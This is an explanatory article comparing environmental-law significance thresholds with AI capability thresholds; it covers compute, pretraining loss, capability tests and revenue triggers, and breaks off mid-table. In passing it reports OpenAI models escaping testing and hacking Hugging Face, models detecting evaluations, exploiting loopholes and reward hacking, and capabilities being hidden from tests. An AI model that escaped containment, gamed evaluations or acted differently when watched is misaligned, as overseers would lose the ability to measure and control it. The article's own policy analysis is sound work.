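# Setting significance thresholds that trigger obligations for dangerous AI capabilities

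## What a significance threshold is

A significance threshold is a stated line that triggers a legal or self-imposed obligation when an activity crosses it. The obligation may be to study the activity's effects, publish the findings, add safeguards or not proceed at all. Environmental law has used such thresholds since 1970, when the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) became law. Companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the lawmakers who regulate them, now set similar thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon.

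A significance threshold attaches a duty to a trigger. The best-known threshold in the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires a federal agency to prepare an environmental impact statement (EIS), a full study of effects and alternatives, for any major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Colburn interprets those words as a risk threshold in *The Risk in Discretion*, though courts have long disagreed about what "significantly" means.

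### Why laws use thresholds

Studying every action in full would cost too much. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, reports in its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Rule* (2020) that environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took a median of 3.5 years from first notice to final decision and had a median length of 447 pages. A 2003 task force put the typical cost at between $250,000 and $2 million. Agencies approve about 100,000 actions a year without a detailed study. At the lower price, full statements for all of them would cost $25 billion a year. This estimate is crude, since a statement on a snow fence would be shorter than one on a highway. But even a tenth of that spending would achieve little, because many of these actions are things like park signs, lease renewals and routine maintenance.

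Studying nothing also does harm. *NEPA Narrowed* (Dobkin, 2025) recounts that before NEPA, the Department of Transportation was known for routing highways along the shortest line between two points, whatever lay in between. Congress passed NEPA largely because it believed that agencies would otherwise keep ignoring such damage. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the same tension in AI policy the "evidence dilemma": rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

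A threshold is the usual compromise. Everyone takes a cheap test, and only those who fail it must do an expensive study. This works only as well as the cheap test, which can trigger a needless study or miss a real harm. The needless study is easier to notice because its cost appears in somebody's budget. A missed harm may surface years later, or nobody may ever trace it to the decision to skip the study.

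### NEPA's three tiers

NEPA applies to "major federal actions", which are broadly what a federal agency proposes to carry out, fund or permit. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, shows the proposing agency's decisions in a flowchart.

The agency first checks whether the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that it has already determined normally has no significant effect. If so, the agency looks for extraordinary circumstances, meaning anything that might make this particular case harmful, and if it finds none, the review ends. If no exclusion fits, the agency considers whether the effects will be significant. If they plainly will be, it prepares an EIS. If it does not know, it writes an environmental assessment (EA), a shorter study to determine whether they will be. The EA leads either to an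 EIS or to a finding of no significant impact (FONSI), the agency's written conclusion that no EIS is needed. Since Congress amended the statute in 2023, the test for an EIS has been a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The yearly counts below and the times for the two lower tiers come from the 2020 analysis by the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ). The time for an EIS comes from CEQ's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), which measures time only up to the final statement and excludes the wait for a decision.

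| Tier | When the agency uses it | Rough number a year | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a class that normally has no significant effect | 100,000 | A few days |
| Environmental assessment | The agency expects no significant effect, or does not know | Over 10,000 | 1 to 18 months, depending on the agency |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency can reasonably foresee a significant effect | 176 | 2.2 years (median for 2024) |

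The first two counts are estimates because agencies do not routinely track exclusions or EAs, and CEQ's estimates differ. Ten thousand EAs would be about 9 percent of the total, but GAO reported a CEQ estimate of less than 5 percent. By either estimate, less than 1 percent of reviews are EISs. The mix also varies with an agency's work. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2012, the Department of Energy used exclusions for 95 percent of its recorded reviews, while the Forest Service used them for 78 percent.

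More recent data fit the pattern. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 32,000 reviews of energy-related actions and found that agencies had excluded 91 percent from further study. Agencies were more likely to study larger solar projects closely, which is what a working threshold should produce. Zapatka and Landau caution that a high exclusion rate is not itself a success, because success depends on whether agencies applied the exclusions to the right actions.

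Agencies base categorical exclusions on experience. Federal agencies have more than 2,000 of them, according to *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, guidance by CEQ's chairman, Scarlett (2026). Under that guidance, an agency that wants a new exclusion should compile a written record to justify it. Agencies often do this by reviewing old EAs. If assessments of similar projects kept ending in a FONSI, the agency has grounds to stop assessing such projects individually. It can also limit the exclusion, for instance to work less than a mile long or on land disturbed by earlier work. Scarlett reads "normally" as "considerably more often than not", so an excluded class may include some harmful projects, which the check for extraordinary circumstances is meant to catch. That check is less strict than GAO's flowchart suggests, because under the 2026 guidance an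 agency that finds such a circumstance may still use the exclusion if it concludes that significant harm is unlikely, or if it changes the project to avoid the harm.

The middle tier is the least stable. An EA is supposed to be short, but an agency that expects a lawsuit over its FONSI has a strong reason to make it longer. Dobkin gives the example of New York City's congestion charge, whose EA was nearly 4,000 pages. New Jersey sued anyway, arguing that the project needed an EIS. By comparison, the EIS for an 88-mile oil railway in Utah was 3,650 pages, including appendices. When the initial screening becomes as long as the full study, the threshold no longer saves much work.

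All these figures predate the permitting law that President Trump signed on December 3, 2026, which gives agencies until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

### The EU directive and CEQA

The European Union's directive on environmental impact assessment, which dates from 1985, sorts projects into two lists. Projects on the first list, such as oil refineries, nuclear power stations and motorways, always need a full assessment. Projects on the second, such as wind farms and urban developments, are screened. Each member state decides whether they need a full assessment, either case by case or by setting its own thresholds, and considers each project's size, location and the kind of impact it may have. A developer whose motorway is on the first list can't avoid the assessment by arguing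 that the motorway is harmless, so the list makes the obligation predictable but sometimes requires a study that a project doesn't need.

CEQA resembles NEPA but governs state and local agencies in California, and it covers private projects that need a discretionary permit. The agency does an initial study and prepares an environmental impact report if the project may have a significant effect. Unlike NEPA, CEQA bars the agency from approving the project as proposed if feasible alternatives or mitigation would substantially lessen its significant effects. The agency can accept the remaining harm only if it explains in writing which benefits outweigh that harm.

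### Thresholds for AI

In AI, thresholds first appeared in company policy. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer describes abilities a model might turn out to have, called capability thresholds, and sets out the safeguards each one requires. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and note that most risk management in the field remains voluntary.

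The EU AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and mitigate the risks. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

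### Inquiry and restraint

Crossing a threshold can oblige people to investigate, to take precautions or to stop. NEPA's threshold requires only investigation. Colburn quotes the Supreme Court's statement that the statute "does not mandate particular results, but simply prescribes the necessary process". When the Utah railway project crossed the threshold, the federal Surface Transportation Board had to study its environmental effects, but nobody had to show that the railway was clean. The Board produced thousands of pages, then approved the railway because it judged that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the environmental damage. A federal appeals court threw out the approval because of gaps in the study, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2025.

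Dobkin contrasts the Clean Air Act with NEPA because the Act sets limits that people must meet, so its thresholds trigger restraint. CEQA lies between the two, since the inquiry it requires can lead to a duty to mitigate. Most frontier safety frameworks contain both kinds of threshold. An early warning sign leads to more testing, and the capability threshold itself calls for stronger safeguards before the developer releases the model or, in some cases, continues to train it. SB 53 adds a duty for developers to disclose and to keep the commitments they make, but each developer still chooses the thresholds in its own framework.

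The distinction matters because a false alarm that triggers restraint keeps a useful product off the market, which does much more harm than paying for an unnecessary inquiry. It makes sense to set thresholds for inquiry low and act on limited evidence, but to require stronger evidence before imposing restraint. If a single threshold triggers both, there will be pressure to raise it, because people who fear the restraint will also resist the inquiry.

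Under NEPA, an agency that does not know whether an effect is significant studies the question further. In 2025, several AI companies instead took precautions before anybody had established that their new models crossed the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and that the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

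### Where the environmental comparison is weak

NEPA binds public agencies, while AI thresholds mostly bind private companies, but in both cases the organization judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. An agency that wants to build a road decides whether the road's effects are significant, just as a company decides whether its model is over the line. The difference is that outsiders can take the agency to court. GAO observes that no agency has the power to enforce NEPA, so opponents sue. They filed 94 cases in 2011 and an average of 129 a year from 2001 to 2008. The threat of a lawsuit changed how agencies behaved. Dobkin notes that the typical review in NEPA's first years was under ten pages long, and agencies began to write fuller ones after a federal appeals court held in 1971 that judges could enforce the statute. Length is a poor measure of quality, but this history gives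 some reason to doubt a threshold that nobody outside the organization can enforce.

The closer parallel is a private project that needs a public authority's approval, as under the EU directive, CEQA or federal permitting rules. The company may supply the analysis, but the authority is responsible for it. A company that releases an AI model in the United States generally needs no such approval.

NEPA is also a poor guide to when a danger is grave enough to stop a project, because its case law deals mainly with whether an agency examined environmental effects carefully enough. Pollution limits and CEQA's duty to mitigate are more useful models for drafting that kind of threshold for AI.

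The things being assessed also differ. A highway's noise, runoff and traffic resemble those of thousands of earlier highways, and that familiarity makes categorical exclusions possible. AI developers have no comparable record of finished assessments with known outcomes. A highway also stays where it is built, whereas anyone can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, once a developer publishes them. The developer cannot recall the copies, whatever is found later. A model's abilities are hard to measure, partly because a model, unlike a wetland, can behave differently when it is being assessed. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release.

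The timing also differs. An agency prepares an EIS while it can still choose another route or build nothing. An AI developer can forecast what a model will be able to do, but can test it directly only after at least part of the training, when it has already spent money and a potentially dangerous model exists. AI policy would also need a faster procedure. The median time for an EIS in 2024 was 2.2 years, and a developer would probably replace a frontier model before then.

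## Choosing what the threshold measures

Ideally, a threshold would measure the probability and severity of the harm a model will cause. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an association of leading AI developers, describes such risk thresholds as the most direct option but hard to apply, because AI lacks the failure records that aviation regulators rely on. Lawmakers and companies therefore use proxies. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, how well the model predicts text, what it can do in tests, and how much its developer earns.

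A good proxy rises with the danger. People can learn its value while the developer can still change course, and the developer can't easily change the number without changing the danger. Few proxies have all three qualities, because the facts available before training starts are a poor guide to what the finished model will do.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, engineers estimate it with a simple product:

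compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that the model uses for each prediction, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer chooses both quantities in advance, so it knows the approximate training compute months before the model exists, when no other measure of the model is available.

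That model would exceed the European threshold but not the American one. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

California's SB 53 sets one threshold for models and another for companies. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers have the strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

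New York's RAISE Act originally combined a similar compute threshold with a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. It also covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language, so New York now uses the same tests as California, 10^26 operations and $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 uses them too.

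The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need nearly four months of uninterrupted work to reach it, and no model on the market had reached it when Biden signed the order. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the number. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass it. The threshold was meant to cover a handful of systems, but the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

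A threshold based on training compute may also miss some of the most capable models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people overestimate the computation used to train the company's Claude models. According to the post, most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and many took considerably less. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post.

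The effect on SB 53 depends on which stages of training McCandlish counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. SB 53 also counts that stage, so the figure can be compared with the law's threshold, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under the law.

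Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer. It earns far more than $500 million a year and needs only one model above the compute threshold to qualify. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same thread, guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, Anthropic must publish a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only the models above the threshold. The duties to publish a transparency report at release and to report critical safety incidents also apply only to those models. If Anthropic has never started to train a model that large, SB 53 does not bind it. Outsiders can't check, because developers generally keep their training compute secret from competitors.

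California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). McCandlish blames the law's compute threshold for the gap. The threshold may not be the only cause, since *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) points out that Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

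Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The lower threshold would help for a while, but if the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, efficiency gains would offset the tenfold cut in about two years.

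Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But developers spend much of it on experiments, training data generation and reinforcement learning, so the compute used in one run is a poor measure of what the model can do.

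Developers would find it hard to fake how much compute they use, but they can easily use less. Maldonado lists distillation among several ways to derive a small model that keeps much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. A developer can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that companies were turning to this kind of "reasoning" while lawmakers still assumed that more capable models would come from larger pretraining runs. Engineers use these methods anyway to save money, so a model can fall below the threshold without anyone intending to evade the law.

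### Pretraining loss

If better algorithms explain the misses, it makes sense to measure what pretraining achieves instead of what it consumes. Pretraining loss does this. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Averaged over N tokens of text that the developer kept out of training, this gives

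L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token)

Perplexity expresses the loss L as e^L. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely words. Lower values are better for both measures. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, because likely tokens can have short codes.

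In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reported the losses of the company's models and argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and may give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is later than they can measure compute but earlier than most capability tests.

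*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces Pachocki's central passage, which proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit to stop at a given limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, and a further limit would follow. One example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity (the loss itself) of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

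OpenAI may be close to that range. Its strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. At the newer rate, OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.7 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. This extrapolation is uncertain because few models lie on the steep part of the curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the bend is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

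A shared limit would require companies to measure loss the same way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply dated December 4, disclosed Anthropic's losses in return, starting at 0.313 for Claude 1, a model from March 2023. That is less than half the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a far better model. OpenAI measures its models on its own private code, so the two companies can't be using the same text. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which makes each token easier to predict. Measuring loss per character on a common dataset would remove most of the problem, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build the dataset fairly easily.

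Kaplan's more basic objection is that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The losses are comparable only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
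| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. A loss threshold of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training.

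The mismatch reversed in 2026. 机器之心 reported that METR estimated a four- to tenfold acceleration in loss but found no comparable jump in the capability index. A threshold based on the 2024 relationship would have been too loose then and might be too strict now. Nobody has a stable way to convert loss into ability, let alone danger.

Loss is also easy to manipulate. Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A developer could adjust the last phase of pretraining, or switch to an objective other than predicting the next token, and report a higher loss without making the finished product worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still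 be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but Larsen and colleagues concede that it could be unclear whether a change of training objective was gaming or honest research.

Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in the reward for one of them can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. In the company's automated audits of four recent models, misconduct scores fell as the underlying model grew stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is thin. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better because of that. However, models with lower loss are harder to monitor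 because they can do more without writing down their reasoning.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss, because an incomplete limit would slow development somewhat and developers could amend it as problems appeared. Their main reservation is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, so a company that broke it, or a thief who stole the methods, could catch up very quickly. Their case for the limit is reasonable for a voluntary pact between a few companies that can see one another's data. It is much weaker for a statute, since a regulator would have to prove that a company had crossed a line the company could easily move.

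### Tested capability

Capability tests measure the danger most directly. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. It reports that capability thresholds have become the most common kind in company frameworks. They are easier to apply than risk thresholds and more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds, but they don't account for how people will use the model after release.

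A general index like the one in Kaplan's comparison can show that o3 is more capable than GPT-4o, but o3's score of 149 doesn't show whether it would help a novice grow a virus. A test for a particular danger can show that more directly, but it can also be easier to game. Kaplan argues that a company can't easily make its model look weak on a general index, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. That argument doesn't hold for a test of pathogen knowledge. Few customers pay for such knowledge, so a developer can train a model to refuse or fail those questions without losing sales. A regulator would want the developer to remove the ability, but the test result may look the same if the developer has only hidden it.

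The other weakness is timing, because nobody can test a model before it exists, and a test that is far too hard for this year's models may be useless next year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's survey of abilities that bear on AI research, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these abilities are becoming harder to measure even as they improve.

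### Regulating companies instead of models

SB 53 uses its $500 million revenue test to spare small developers the cost of the strictest duties. Revenue doesn't measure what a particular model can do, and the law doesn't use it for that. It is useful as a threshold because accountants have already calculated it and companies want it to be high. Including affiliates' revenue also makes it harder for a company to stay below the threshold by splitting itself up.

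There are broader reasons to regulate companies rather than individual models. Some of a company's dangerous work doesn't end in a product. By November 2026 Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, while its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face escaped during testing. Duties that begin when a model goes on sale come too late for such cases. Securing model weights, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents are also things an organization does once for all its models. Deciding each year whether a company is covered takes less work than deciding it for every version of every model.

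Kaplan's account of how compute is used supports this approach. If a company can stay at the frontier by spending heavily on experiments and lightly on each training run, its total spending is more informative than the size of any single run. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, argues for limits on AI research itself, because caps on individual models let better methods accumulate unused. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) suggests tracking how much of the work of developing new models is done by AI, which is also a measure of the company rather than the model.

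There are serious objections to using company size as the threshold, most obviously when size is measured by revenue. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train the most capable model and still fall short of a $500 million revenue threshold. Annual spending on AI research, or total compute, would be a better trigger, although companies would argue over what counts as research. A small firm that distills a dangerous model from a larger one would probably escape any test of company size. Company size can determine which companies must have a safety framework, but not which model needs stronger safeguards or when training should stop.

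A statute's coverage depends on how it combines its tests as well as on which tests it uses. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers with both a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million, so a developer below either threshold is exempt from them. If meeting one threshold were enough, the law would also cover low-revenue developers of large models and high-revenue developers that train capable models with less compute, but it would include large companies whose models are harmless.

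### Size lists and case-by-case criteria

Environmental law has long used crude measures of size. The EU's environmental impact directive requires a full assessment for any quarry larger than 25 hectares and any thermal power station with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more. Developers and neighbors can both tell from the site plan whether a project needs a full assessment.

Size is only part of what makes a project harmful. A small quarry beside a rare wetland may do more damage than a large one on exhausted farmland. Ireland set thresholds by area alone for several kinds of project on the directive's second list, including 50 hectares for peat extraction. No peat project had undergone an assessment, although mechanized extraction was steadily destroying the bogs. The European Commission took Ireland to court, and in 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had exceeded its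 discretion, because a state that sets thresholds must also consider the nature and location of projects.

Case-by-case criteria avoid this mistake but are less predictable. Someone has to examine each project and defend the conclusion, which is why the screening documents for New York's congestion charge ran to thousands of pages. The directive combines both methods in its two lists.

A compute threshold selects models by size alone, so it can miss a modest model that may be dangerous because its developer trained it on virology data. The EU AI Act partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, after considering criteria such as its benchmark results, the kinds of input it handles and its number of users. SB 53 has no comparable route, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in California,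 regardless of its capabilities.

Hectares are a better measure than FLOP in two respects. First, digging up a hectare of bog destroys about as much bog now as it did in 1985, whereas a given amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, so a compute threshold needs regular revision even if nobody's view of the danger changes. Second, anyone can measure a quarry from the air, but a regulator has to get the figure for a model's compute from its developer.

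### A cheap filter before a capability test

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute is at best an initial filter for models that may deserve a closer look. This is also the most sensible way to combine the measures. Compute, which is easy to measure, determines which models are tested, and the test results determine which of those need safeguards.

The filter has to be low, because a later test can correct a false alarm but not a miss. Suppose that a filter catches 60 percent of dangerous models and the capability test recognizes 90 percent of those it examines, so that together they find 54 percent. With a perfect test, they would still find only 60 percent. With the original test and a lower filter that caught 95 percent, they would find about 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same limit applies to any two screens used in sequence. This favors a threshold nearer to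 10^25 than to 10^26, provided that crossing it triggers only testing and disclosure.

A low filter can burden both evaluators and developers. The Forum warns that compute thresholds may inundate evaluators with large but benign models, and Maldonado describes excessive coverage as a tax on developers whose products pose no catastrophic risk. Maldonado instead proposes a definition based on capability, which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would keep up to date. With a capability definition alone, however, somebody has to test a model to learn whether the law applies to it. A quick, standard set of tests would reduce the burden on developers just over the threshold, much as an environmental assessment is supposed to spare an agency the full study.

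The measures also become available in a useful order. A developer knows its planned compute before training starts, which is when it should book evaluators and prepare security. It knows the loss after pretraining, and an unexpectedly low figure is a good reason to test early, before reinforcement learning adds more abilities. Kaplan favors keeping loss for this purpose, alongside a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Pachocki's proposal also allowed for "other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than their exchange suggests.

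Some dangerous models will fall below any threshold, particularly distilled models and those trained on specialized data. A statute can let a regulator order tests on such a model when there is specific evidence of danger, such as a surprising benchmark result or an incident. A company-level trigger would also cover a large developer's efficient models, even if none of them took 10^25 FLOP to train.

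## Setting the level and wording the test

Once lawmakers or a company have decided what to measure, they must decide how much is too much, and describe that level in words that different people will apply in the same way. NEPA's use of "significantly" shows how hard it is to find such words. Chief Judge Henry Friendly, dissenting in the federal appeals case *Hanly v. Kleindienst* (1972), observed that "significant" can mean anything from "not trivial" to "momentous". Depending on which meaning an agency takes, it will study nearly everything or almost nothing.

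### How "significantly" became a list

*Hanly* concerned a jail that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, wanted to build beside the courthouse in lower Manhattan. The agency decided that the jail needed no EIS, and neighbors sued. The majority told the agency to consider both how far the jail's effects would exceed those of existing uses in the area and how much harm it would do in absolute terms, including what it added to existing problems. By the first measure, one more highway in a district full of highways matters less than a highway through a roadless park. The second measure is needed because one more factory may make the air intolerable in a district already full of them. The court sent the case back and required the agency to let the public submit facts before it decided again.

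In 1978 CEQ wrote a definition into its NEPA rules. Agencies had to consider an action's context, meaning the place and the people it would affect, and its intensity, meaning how severe the effects would be. For a single building, the context was usually the neighborhood and not the country. The rule listed ten factors for judging intensity, of which these are the main ones:

- effects on public health or safety
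- nearby wetlands, parks, farmland or historic sites
- how controversial the effects are likely to be
- how uncertain the effects are, and whether they involve unique or unknown risks
- whether the action would set a precedent for others
- whether it contributes to a significant cumulative effect
- harm to endangered species or their habitat
- a possible violation of environmental law

The rule had no numbers and gave the factors no weights, so two competent officials could apply it to the same road and disagree. In *Ocean Advocates* (2005), a case about an oil refinery's dock in Washington State, another federal appeals court held that a single factor may be enough to require an EIS. The list was most useful for exposing omissions, because a judge can see that an agency never discussed uncertainty but can't easily tell whether it gave uncertainty the right weight. CEQ withdrew its NEPA regulations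 in 2025, though decades of court decisions are based on this definition.

### California's numerical thresholds

CEQA's guidelines encourage agencies to adopt more precise tests, called thresholds of significance. Each sets a level for a particular effect, and the agency will normally treat an effect above that level as significant and one below it as insignificant. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of greater Los Angeles, uses a threshold of 55 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day for a project in operation. Before an agency adopts a threshold for general use, it must hold a public review and support the threshold with substantial evidence.

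When a project emits 50 pounds a day, which is below the threshold, the agency should still briefly explain why staying below it makes the effect insignificant. It must also consider any substantial evidence that the effect may be significant anyway, for example because the project would be next to a school. A California appeals court enforced this principle in 2004 against the Amador Water Agency, which planned to replace an old canal with a pipeline and so reduce the flow in nearby streams. The court held that an agency can't use a threshold as a reason to ignore other evidence of harm.

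This arrangement would suit AI capability tests. A developer could set a threshold score on a virology test and still have to respond to outside evidence that a model below that score had helped someone culture a virus. The score would settle most cases with little effort, and the developer would have to consider other evidence only when somebody had found some.

### Thresholds that exempt a whole class

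A precise threshold can still be far too high. In *Kraaijeveld* (1996), a Dutch company challenged a dike reinforcement plan that would have cut off its access to the water. The Netherlands required an environmental assessment only for dikes at least 5 kilometers long with a cross-section of at least 250 square meters. The European Court of Justice ruled that a state exceeds its discretion if its thresholds exempt practically all projects of a given type in advance, unless the exempted projects, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. It left the Dutch courts to apply that test to the dikes.

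Austria's threshold for urban development had the same fault. In *WertInvest* (2023), a developer wanted to rebuild a hotel and add a tower inside Vienna's historic center, a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Austrian law required an assessment only if a development both covered at least 15 hectares and had more than 150,000 square meters of floor space. The project covered about 1.5 hectares and had roughly 89,000 square meters of floor space. Few building sites in an old city are close to 15 hectares. The court ruled that the EU directive did not permit thresholds like these, and that the authorities had to consider the site's location when deciding whether the project needed an assessment.

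The *Kraaijeveld* test is a good check on any AI threshold. A drafter can list the models that would fall below the threshold and ask whether the whole group is harmless. SB 53's compute threshold does badly on this test if, as McCandlish reported, it misses most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier.

The legal remedy is harder to transfer to AI. European judges could overrule the national thresholds because the directive takes precedence over national law and itself requires an assessment of projects "likely to have significant effects". SB 53 leaves capability thresholds to the companies, so a company could probably choose a threshold that its models won't reach for years and still comply.

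### The wording of company thresholds

A company decides which capabilities need a threshold before it sets the level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves thresholds for risks that meet all five of its criteria: the harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. This is a narrower test than the 1978 NEPA rule, under which a single factor could be enough. A reversible harm that builds up slowly would fail OpenAI's last criterion, however large it became.

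Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind applies to its models, sets the level by first identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. It then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause such harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes its thresholds by what a model could help people do. The table summarizes the three companies' current wording.

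| Company and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
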